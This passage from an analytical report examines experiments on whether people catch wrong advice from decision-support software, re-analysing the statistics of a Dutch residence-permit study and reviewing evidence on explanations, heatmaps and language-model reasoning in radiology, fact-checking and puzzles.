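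*Algorithmic Governance* (2025), a thesis on Dutch asylum procedures, describes Case Matcher, a tool that the service's asylum officers use to retrieve similar past cases. The experiment did not include this kind of software.

### Checking the statistics

The paper tests its results with an analysis of variance, which divides a measure of the differences between group averages by a measure of chance variation. The resulting ratio, *F*, is large when the differences are hard to attribute to chance. This *F* is unrelated to the *F* used above for false overrides. The paper gives an *F* of 421.42 for experience and 86.42 for the type of advice. Both are far too high because the paper divides by the interaction term, 1.18, instead of the usual choice, the variation among people in the same group, which is 8.33.

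Penn State's *Random Effects and Introduction to Mixed Models* explains that dividing by the interaction is correct when the levels of both factors are random samples from a larger population. Janssen and colleagues chose which kinds of advice and experience groups to compare rather than sampling them at random, so the right divisor is the within-group variation. Recalculating with that divisor gives an *F* of about 59.6 for experience and 12.2 for advice.

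Correcting the error term strengthens the evidence. The paper's p-values of 0.002 and 0.011 come from an error term with only two degrees of freedom, while the usual within-group term has 174. With the within-group term, both p-values are below 0.001. The published interaction also looks wrong, because its sum of squares is 2.36 but the published averages imply about 10.4. Using 10.4 raises the interaction's *F* from 0.14 to about 0.62 and lowers the p-value to about 0.54, which is still no evidence of an interaction.

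A significant overall result for the type of advice does not show which kinds of advice differ from each other. The paper says that rules and machine learning differ significantly, but reports no separate test of that pair. Abdi and Williams (2010), in *Newman-Keuls Test and Tukey Test*, describe two standard ways to make such comparisons. Both divide the difference between two averages by √(8.33/60), where 60 is the number of scores per condition. The results, again recalculated from the published figures, are:

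| Comparison | Difference | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and no advice | 2.60 | 6.98 |
| Machine learning and no advice | 1.45 | 3.89 |
| Rules and machine learning | 1.15 | 3.09 |

The Tukey test, which corrects for making three comparisons at once, requires a value of about 3.35. Both algorithms clearly beat no advice by this standard, but the advantage of rules over machine learning is not statistically significant. It would be significant under the more lenient Newman-Keuls test, which requires only about 2.8 for neighbouring averages. The advantage may be real, but a result that depends on the choice of test is weak support for telling governments which kind of algorithm to use.

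All of these calculations assume that the 180 scores are independent, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they are. Its design overview lists 30 inexperienced and 30 experienced participants in each of the three conditions, which could mean 180 people. But the text says the researchers continued until they had "30 experienced and nonexperienced participants in total", and describes participants as receiving cases with no support, machine learning and business rules. This seems more likely to mean that the same people took part in every condition. Participants took between 20 and 75 minutes, so if each decided 30 cases in all three conditions, the fastest averaged about 13 seconds per case.

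If the same people did take part in every condition, the right analysis would compare each person's scores across conditions. The advantage of rules could then become statistically significant, because a correlation of only about 0.16 between people's scores with rules and with machine learning would be enough to pass the Tukey test. The evidence on experience would be weaker, with 60 people instead of 180, but a difference of 3.3 correct decisions would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

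### What the authors advise

Janssen and colleagues admit that critics could say the experiment was too simple and set people up to make wrong decisions. Real cases are messier, and real algorithms are usually right more often. They argue that the results still indicate what can happen under time pressure, though they set no time limit and did not measure how long each decision took. Several people dropped out because they found the experiment too long, and some others because they disliked having to choose every time. The scores therefore come from people patient enough to finish, who may also have read the cases more carefully than average.

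The paper's first recommendation is to involve more than one person in a decision, because no participant detected all the mistakes. But elsewhere it says that a small portion of participants decided every case correctly, which someone with an algorithm could do only by rejecting all its wrong recommendations. Perhaps the perfect scores came from people without advice, but the paper does not say so.

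A second reviewer could help even if a few people can manage alone. If two experienced reviewers each catch 82% of wrong advice, work independently, and can each block a decision, they let through about 3% of the errors. They also block more correct recommendations, and they will let through more than 3% of the errors if they tend to miss the same ones. The paper reports, encouragingly, that no single case "was dominated by incorrect decisions". If this means that most people decided each case correctly, the mistakes were spread across cases, and a majority vote would have got every case right. In an office, though, the second reviewer may see the first one's decision and agree with it.

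*Beyond AI advice* examines a different way to use a second person. The first person and the AI judge the case separately, and the second person decides only when they disagree. According to the paper's formula, people who are right 71% of the time would reach 87% with software that is right 90% of the time, a large gain but still less accurate than the software alone. With software that is right half the time, as in the Dutch experiment, they would stay at 71%.

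Janssen and colleagues also advise governments that already use business rules to be reluctant to replace them with machine learning. They suggest that officials handle exceptions manually and that agencies automate only suitable decisions. The caution is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the comparison between the algorithms gave a borderline result and the researchers decided how often each one erred. An agency would need to know how often its own rules and a real model make mistakes on its cases.

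Finally, they call training "key" to people's ability to find mistakes, but the experiment did not test this. Everyone received instructions, no group received extra training, and having once applied for a residence permit does not count as training in checking algorithms. Training may still work, but showing that requires experiments that compare trained people with untrained ones.

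## When explanations help people find errors and when they do not

People in the Dutch immigration experiment did best when they could open the rules and input data behind a recommendation, but the published scores do not show whether they used this information to catch errors. Catching an error with an explanation takes several steps. Suppose again that a clerk has typed a salary of €2,450 instead of €3,450, and the software advises the official to refuse the permit.

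The official has to open and read the rule trace, then compare the salary in it with a source outside the software, such as the employment contract. If the figures differ, the official has to notice this, realise that it changes the outcome, and then reject the advice and grant the permit.

Anyone who fails at one step misses the error, so the chance of catching it is the product of the chances of success at each step. With invented figures, officials might read the trace in 80% of such cases, open the contract in half of those, notice the difference 90% of the time and act on it 90% of the time. They would then catch 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the mistyped salaries. Even if printing the salary in bold raised the noticing rate to 100%, they would catch only 36%. If the agency instead put the contract on the same screen, and officials who read the trace then compared the figures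 90% of the time rather than half the time, they would catch about 58%.

### How each step can fail

People with many cases to get through may skip the explanation, or read it so closely that they neglect the case. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning.

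An explanation does not help people find errors when it contains nothing they can check against independent evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two explanations that highlight text, but only the first makes the AI's answer easier to check. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so only someone who reads the whole review discovers the error.

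The weights in a feature list are hard to check for a similar reason. The list may show +1.4 beside the salary, but no document in the permit file gives the correct weight for a salary of €2,450. The official can still check the salary against the contract, but doesn't need the weight to do that.

Sometimes the official compares everything and finds nothing odd because the software gave a wrong answer for a believable reason, as with the missing exception for recent graduates. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely reveal an error clearly. In their example of one that does, an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung.

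Even a flaw this obvious does not prove that the advice is wrong. The patient may still have cancer, in which case a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the misplaced highlight overrides correct advice. A more careful doctor has to examine the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Fok and Weld add that people often find it easier to explain away a discrepancy than to investigate it.

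### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often unconsciously weigh whether checking advice is worth the effort. They can accept the advice, do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the advice. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

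Many earlier experiments did not meet this condition. When people answer questions about a passage, reading the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage. When they estimate the calories in a photographed meal, checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked online participants to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

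People who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes of 50 × 50 squares. The researchers found no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares. They had predicted this for the smallest mazes, which people can solve easily without help. But the estimates for the small mazes are imprecise. On the scale of the statistical model, the path reduced overreliance by 1.74 in the large mazes and by 0.16 in the smallest. The 95% interval for the smallest mazes runs from about −1.7 to 2.2, so the path may have helped as much there as in the large ones.

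Better evidence comes from participants who received the path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They had the same information as participants who saw the path highlighted, but they followed more wrong suggestions, about as many as participants who got no explanation.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. Fifteen people are too few to establish that overreliance disappears, and the method would be hard to use elsewhere because the software had to detect that the path had crossed a wall. If software could detect its own errors, it would be better for it to withdraw the advice.

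The rewards for being right also mattered. Participants who could earn $0.50 for each correct maze followed fewer wrong suggestions than when they could earn only $0.01. A simple formula shows why. If people expect a share *e* of the advice to be wrong, gain *B* from a correct decision and can find every error at a cost *k*, checking pays when

*eB* > *k*

If someone expects one suggestion in five to be wrong, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one, ignoring the work of finding the right exit afterwards. If they expect only one in a hundred to be wrong, a check is worth at most half a cent even with the larger bonus. An office with reliable software therefore has to make checking very easy or give officials other reasons to do it.

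The maze experiments were a favourable test of explanations in one respect. Every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path, so anyone who followed the path carefully could find the error. A rule trace with a mistyped salary, by contrast, looks sound, and the official has to check the salary against the contract to find the error.

### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld go further, arguing that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that the person can use them to verify the answer. They list 29 earlier tests of explanations and judge that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people given just a recommendation and a confidence score also did better than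 either alone.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. The pattern would be more convincing if someone who had not seen the results had classified them. Catching errors is also different from outperforming both the person and the AI working alone, because an explanation might help people catch more wrong advice and still leave them less accurate than a very good AI.

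Researchers could also test predictions that follow from the argument. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must say which exit has the shortest route. An AI names one and draws the route to it. They expect this to help little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other exits. If the AI drew the shortest route to each exit, the person could compare them.

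The same difficulty arises with residence permits. A trace with one failed salary condition shows that the applicant does not qualify under that rule, but it does not show whether another rule applies. If the trace also listed every exception the software had checked, with the facts used for each, an official who knows about the exception for recent graduates could more easily notice that it was missing.

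Fok and Weld also distinguish verifiability from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the way the AI reached its answer. A complete list of a large model's weights, for example, is faithful but useless for checking an answer, while an unfaithful explanation can be useful if it points to evidence that settles the question. They argue that verifiability matters more for a single decision. But someone auditing the whole system for bias needs to know what it computed.

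Sometimes no one can verify an answer at the time of the decision. An official can check whether a salary meets a threshold, but not whether a visitor will overstay a visa next year. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files. The AI recommends both as unlikely to default, but one later defaults and the other repays. A study that scores decisions by their outcomes would count a loan officer who accepted both recommendations as overreliant in the first case and correct in the second. An explanation could not have helped the officer predict which applicant would default, though it might still reveal a factual mistake in a file.

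### Explanations that persuade

An explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer, so someone who reads it without checking the reasons may follow the advice more readily than if there had been no explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported this effect in tasks that included judging the sentiment of texts and answering logic questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations seemed to make people rely more on the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

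The cost-benefit account explains part of this. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no more reason to check than they would without the explanation. They should then do about as well as people given only the advice, but Bansal and colleagues found that they accepted more wrong advice. The explanations must somehow have made the advice more convincing. The hard-to-read paths in the maze experiments did not have this effect, perhaps because a string of directions does not sound like an argument.

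In a recent used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, half of the 240 participants saw a written reason with the AI's verdict on the price. Those who saw reasons accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

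Mishra and colleagues tested whether the reasons affected right and wrong advice differently, and found no significant difference (*p* about 0.4). The results above therefore do not establish that the reasons helped people recognise right advice and did no harm otherwise. The reasons may have made people a little more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. However, each participant judged only about four cars on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment cannot rule out a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

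Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, again because most of the AI's advice was right. People accepted right advice 4.7 points more often and rejected wrong advice 2.3 points less often. The AI was right on 75% of the cars and wrong on the other 25%, so the gain was 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3.0 points. If the AI had been right only a third of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the gain would have been about zero.

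Some participants also saw the verdicts that the same language model reached from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. When these two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have treated the agreement as evidence that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

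When the two verdicts conflicted, showing participants the conflict had almost no effect on how often they rejected wrong advice (46.7%, compared with 46.2% when it was not shown). Ignoring the conflict was reasonable in this experiment, because the AI was as likely to be right when the verdicts conflicted as when they agreed, but nobody had told the participants this. In a real system, conflicting verdicts may well be a sign of error, and an agency that wants its staff to take them seriously would probably have to explain what they mean.

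Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations might lead people into error. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the input data so that an otherwise 98% accurate model was wrong half the time. About half of the participants saw which features had influenced each of the model's predictions.

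Across both groups, with and without explanations, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.600 times, so the advice did more harm than good. The published correlations imply that participants with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes each than those without, but with 200 participants a difference of that size could be due to chance.

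The paper's main argument rests on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the task. Those who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome. Participants who held either of these views more strongly tended to make more harmful changes. But among participants with similar views on both competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. In standardised units, this protective effect was −0.255 and the combined effect through competence and responsibility was +0.428, so the total effect was +0.173.

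An explanation could plausibly help people judge a recommendation and also make them feel less responsible for it. But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and people formed their own impressions of transparency. Someone who has just followed the AI on most of the cars may afterwards describe it as clear and competent to justify that choice. The explanations also had only a small effect on perceived transparency (0.192). Multiplying this by perceived transparency's total effect on harmful changes (0.173) gives about 0.03, so the explanations would hardly have affected the number of harmful changes by this route.

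### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Most of these participants were members of the public doing tasks that were not part of their jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps on professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a score below 90 meant that the AI suspected a defect or lesion. The researchers randomly chose about half of each group to see a heatmap as well.

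The table compares the results with those for written reasons in the used-car experiment. Sensitivity is *d′*, calculated here from the group averages, so it is approximate.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 6.5% | 86.4% | 2.61 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 1.4% | 96.9% | 4.06 |
| Radiologists, score only | 27.6% | 57.7% | 0.79 |
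| Radiologists, with heatmap | 17.9% | 50.8% | 0.94 |
| Car buyers, verdict only | 30.1% | 40.0% | 0.27 |
| Car buyers, with written reason | 25.4% | 37.7% | 0.35 |

The factory workers with heatmaps rejected more wrong advice and less right advice, which is what an explanation should achieve. The radiologists' results look more like the car buyers'. Their accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with heatmaps, on a measure that gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. They also rejected somewhat less of the wrong advice, but Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that drop, so we can't conclude that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors.

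The extra accuracy was still valuable, since a false alarm can mean an unnecessary scan. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions both with and without heatmaps, but the published averages imply that heatmaps reduced false alarms from about 32% to 23% of the lesion-free X-rays. The radiologists with heatmaps also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which scored 82.2%. A person and an AI together can therefore outperform the AI alone even when the person catches no more of its errors than before.

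The detection rates in both experiments depend heavily on which images the AI got wrong, because there were so few of them. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong about five of the circuit boards and five of the X-rays, with three false alarms and two misses in each set.

A likely reason for the difference between the factory workers and the radiologists is that every factory worker, with or without a heatmap, also had a picture of a faultless board. When the heatmap marked a spot, the worker could check the same spot in the picture to see whether a component was missing. This comparison provided independent evidence and was quick. Workers took about five seconds per image, with or without a heatmap. The radiologists had no picture of the same lungs without a lesion. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to decide whether a shadow was a lesion, which is the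 hard part of the task.

The factory AI was also more accurate, and its heatmaps may have been better. Senoner and colleagues gave every worker the reference picture, so they cannot say how much it contributed. When they repeated the factory task online with people who had no experience of it, heatmaps raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the workers. Specialist knowledge was evidently not essential, which fits the idea that the comparison with the reference picture was easy. If so, an agency that checks passports with heatmaps could try showing a genuine passport of the same type beside each scan.

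Image explanations have helped less when the model had a built-in bias. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that they did not keep clinicians from being misled by such a model. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of this design in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points compared with unexplained advice. They suggest that seeing a biased model could have lowered participants' trust in the AI. Lower trust might explain a small gain when the advice was right, but it would not explain a failure to catch errors, because people who trust a biased model less should catch more of them.

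### Averages across many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations decided more accurately than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). Most of this gain came from the advice. Adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone (95% CI: 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 would have meant about one more correct decision in a hundred.

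Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. The average gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

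Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The comparison covered lists or maps of influential features, similar examples, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type. Fok and Weld's two highlighted texts illustrate this, as do the heatmaps, which helped factory workers but not radiologists reject wrong advice.

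An average can hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others, but the data contain only a little evidence of this. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average gain was still only 0.10, so explanations apparently made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments. Haag did not analyse right and wrong advice separately, so explanations may still have changed how many errors people caught, even in studies where accuracy hardly changed.

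In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, Mishra and colleagues report, the combination did worse on average. An agency may still have good reasons to leave decisions to a person, such as the need for someone to answer for them. But if it expects that person to make the software's decisions more accurate, the small gains in Haag's analysis are little reason to think that adding explanations will be enough.

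## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation, whether or not the explanation reflects how the software reached that recommendation. Researchers have begun to test whether such explanations can still help people catch wrong advice.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had a language model judge whether claims from fact-checking websites were true or false and explain each verdict. The explanations supported the verdict whether or not it was correct, so readers could not take that support as a sign that the verdict was right.

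A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought. The answer can then depend on the written reasoning, but that reasoning may still omit something that influenced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in the answer.

Whether reading the reasons should change anyone's mind depends on how often wrong answers come with convincing ones. Suppose a reader finds the reasons convincing in a share *a* of the cases with right advice and a share *b* of those with wrong advice. Then

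odds that convincing advice is right = odds before reading × *a*/*b*

Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time. If a model argues equally well for right and wrong answers, advice with convincing reasons is still right only 80% of the time. But if the reasons for wrong answers often contain a visible flaw, readers might find the reasons convincing for 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Convincing reasons then raise the chance that the advice is right to 89%, and unconvincing ones lower it to 42%. Making all the reasons more fluent brings those two rates, 90% and 45%, closer together and makes the explanation less useful.

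One such flaw occurred in the fact-checking experiment, where a claim said that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had invested in building it. The model correctly judged the claim false, but with only 31% certainty. One of its reasons for doubt was that a document contained the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", which seemed to support the claim. But the words came from a headline that began "No, a professor didn't say", so anyone who opened the document could see that the model had left out the part that reversed their meaning.

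People who don't open the document have to judge the text by its appearance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers used similar shortcuts, such as relying on an AI agent's plan to know what it would do.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence that written reasons can help professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one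 of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and did not correct its mistakes.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with a brief reason or none | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, the time they took and the length of the text.

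The radiologists also relied on the advice more selectively when they saw the steps. That group accepted correct diagnoses most often, while the group that saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice most often. This pattern is consistent with radiologists using the reasoning to find errors. The steps might, for example, have let a radiologist notice that GPT-4 had described something that was not in the image.

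However, the format changed the advice as well as the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When it ranked five diagnoses, the first was right in 13 cases. Step-by-step reasoning had a 7.2-point advantage over a single diagnosis, and the one additional right diagnosis could account for roughly five of those points. Better advice could explain all of the 9.7-point advantage over the ranked list, because GPT-4's first suggestion was 15 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the list.

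The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice has the same weakness. One group saw four wrong diagnoses and another saw seven wrong first suggestions, and the additional errors may have been unusually plausible. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the researchers would have needed to attach different explanations to the same diagnoses. The results are still encouraging, particularly because the benefit was similar for general radiologists and specialists, but they don't establish that the steps themselves helped radiologists notice the errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report both a benefit and a harm.

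The poor result for the list is a little surprising, since doctors routinely work with lists of possible diagnoses. Fok and Weld also expected that showing a route to every exit of a maze would help people compare the exits. But a maze has a fixed number of exits, whereas a list of five diagnoses may omit the right one, as GPT-4's did in 20% of the cases. A radiologist who carefully compares the five may be less likely to think of a sixth.

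Showing arguments on both sides may work better. *Evaluative AI* presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the conclusion to the person. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it with people selecting the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, they chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations. This result covers only cases in which the AI was wrong, so part of the gain could have come from greater suspicion of everything the AI produced.

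### Puzzles and logic questions

Written reasons did not help students solve visual puzzles in the experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The students looked at a grid of shapes and picked the missing panel from eight options, earning 10 shekels for each correct answer.

In one experiment, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Some explanations were heatmaps and others were text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. The analysis covers the 206 cases where the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were correct 33.7% of the time both after seeing its answer and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it. The explanations had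 no detectable effect in either case, but with 27 students, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

Students' confidence in their first answer seemed to matter more. Those least sure of it switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, while those most sure switched 36% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that this reluctance to switch helps confident students when the AI is wrong but hurts them when it is right.

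Another experiment compared separate groups of students, 100 in total. Each student worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw an explanation and from 37.5% when they saw probabilities for the possible answers. It called the difference statistically significant, but gave the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a mistake. A later revision says the differences in recovery were not statistically significant.

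The strength of this evidence depends on how closely each student's answers were related. The two percentages match 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80, or 20 students per group with four wrong answers each. If all 80 answers in a group were independent, a simple test would give a *p*-value of roughly 0.002. But a student who is good at these puzzles will probably recover from several errors, and everyone saw the same few puzzles. If each student's four answers carried only as much information as one, the *p*-value would be roughly 0.13. These two groups also had the lowest and highest recovery rates of several groups, and comparing only the extremes makes the difference look larger than it is.

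The probabilities may have helped more than the explanations, but the experiment does not establish this. With eight options, a student could also notice the AI's error and still choose a wrong panel.

On logic questions from the American law school admission test, however, students who saw explanations by a language model had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors. The study had 80 students, and the other groups included students who saw explanations by human experts or the AI's probabilities. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people follow more wrong advice on tasks that included logic questions, so the effect of explanations evidently depends on more than the subject of the questions.

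One reason may be that students can compare a verbal argument with a verbal question line by line, but have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture to check it. The quality of the text probably mattered too. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to tell it how many there were. The probabilities also differed. In the puzzles they were often spread over several answers, which warned students that the AI was unsure, whereas in the logic questions the model often assigned almost all the probability to a wrong answer. The experiments changed all of these things at once, so they cannot show which one made the difference.

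### Reasons and evidence side by side

In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people online and gave each person eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty figure. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used, so participants who saw reasons could compare them with the sources without leaving the page.

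Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The sensitivity figures in the table come from the group averages, with "more research" counted as rejecting the verdict.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

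The three groups were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the groups used the verdicts, and no sign that the reasons had a different effect when the verdict was right than when it was wrong.

The reasons did affect how much people read. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. Participants who saw reasons judged about as well as those who didn't, so the reasons may have worked as useful summaries. But an official who gets used to reading summaries could be misled when one misrepresents the file, as happened in the Canadian refusal with invented job duties.

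Some participants did catch errors through the text. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Participants also rated explanations as more useful when the verdict was right (5.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when it was wrong (4.56). The difference was even larger (5.16 compared with 4.24) in the group without reasons, whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the certainty figure. People apparently gave low ratings to whatever accompanied a verdict they doubted, so the ratings don't show that they noticed weak reasoning.

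Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents let people evaluate the AI well, whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible because participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. A group with reasons but no documents might have followed many more wrong verdicts.

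The ease of opening the documents probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. In their own experiment the documents were on the same page, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. But the researchers had also adjusted the task after a trial run in which people read the documents and ignored the AI, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. An official with a queue of cases may be less curious and can't always choose to do more research.

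### When no answer is wrong

When a decision has several defensible answers, even a reader who checks every sentence of an explanation may find nothing wrong. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) demonstrates this with AI agents that analysed the same data to answer the same research question but chose different variables, statistical methods and ways of combining time periods. A separate AI filtered out analyses with clear errors. The paper warns that when defensible analyses are easy to produce, people can report only the ones they like.

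An AI that recommends one of these options and gives good reasons for it may strongly influence people's choices without making an error. The detection rate *H* does not apply, because there is no wrong advice to reject. Researchers can still measure deference by randomly choosing which defensible option the AI recommends. If 70% of people choose option A when the AI recommends it, and 40% choose A when it recommends B, the recommendation shifts the share choosing A by 30 percentage points. The 70% alone would exaggerate the AI's influence, since many people would have chosen A anyway.

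A high rate of deference in such an experiment would not show that people also accept wrong answers, but it would matter where officials have discretion, for example in judging whether a visitor's family ties are strong enough to make a return home likely. Two officials could reasonably disagree, but if the same software advises both, its recommendations could determine the outcome of thousands of cases. An agency could reduce this influence by showing officials the best argument for each defensible decision.

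### Making written reasons easier to check

None of the experiments with radiologists, puzzles or fact-checking compared easily checkable reasons with vague ones for the same advice. But together with the evidence on verification, they suggest how an agency could ask a language model to write its reasons. The permit explanation could look like this:

1. The contract states: "The gross monthly salary is €2,450" (page 2).
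2. The law requires a salary of at least €3,000 (section 4).
3. The software considered the exceptions for researchers and for staff transferred within a company. Neither applies.

When an explanation lists its steps separately, an official can check each one against a different source and find which is false. When one sentence combines the steps, as in "the salary is too low and no exemption applies", a mistake about the salary looks the same as a mistake about the exemption.

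A quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase because the official knows which words to look for. If page 2 of the contract gives €3,450, the mistake is obvious. Ordinary software can search the contract for the quoted words before the official sees the explanation, and flag any quotation that is missing. This would catch invented quotations but not misleading ones, such as the words about the windmill, which were in the headline. The explanation should therefore show the whole sentence, preferably in the original document with the passage highlighted.

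The official also has to be able to look up the facts. An official can't check "the applicant's profile resembles that of people who overstay" against a record, but can check "the applicant overstayed a visa in 2023". The model may still have reached its recommendation in some other way, but the official can at least find out whether the stated ground for refusal is true.

Adding steps to an explanation can make a false statement harder to catch. An official who has time to check only three statements, picked at random, has a 75% chance of checking the one false statement if the explanation has four statements and a 25% chance if it has twelve. Long explanations can also discourage people from checking them. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an AI agent's reasoning because of time,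 fatigue or too much information. An agency could keep the main explanation to the few facts that decide the case and put the rest behind a link.

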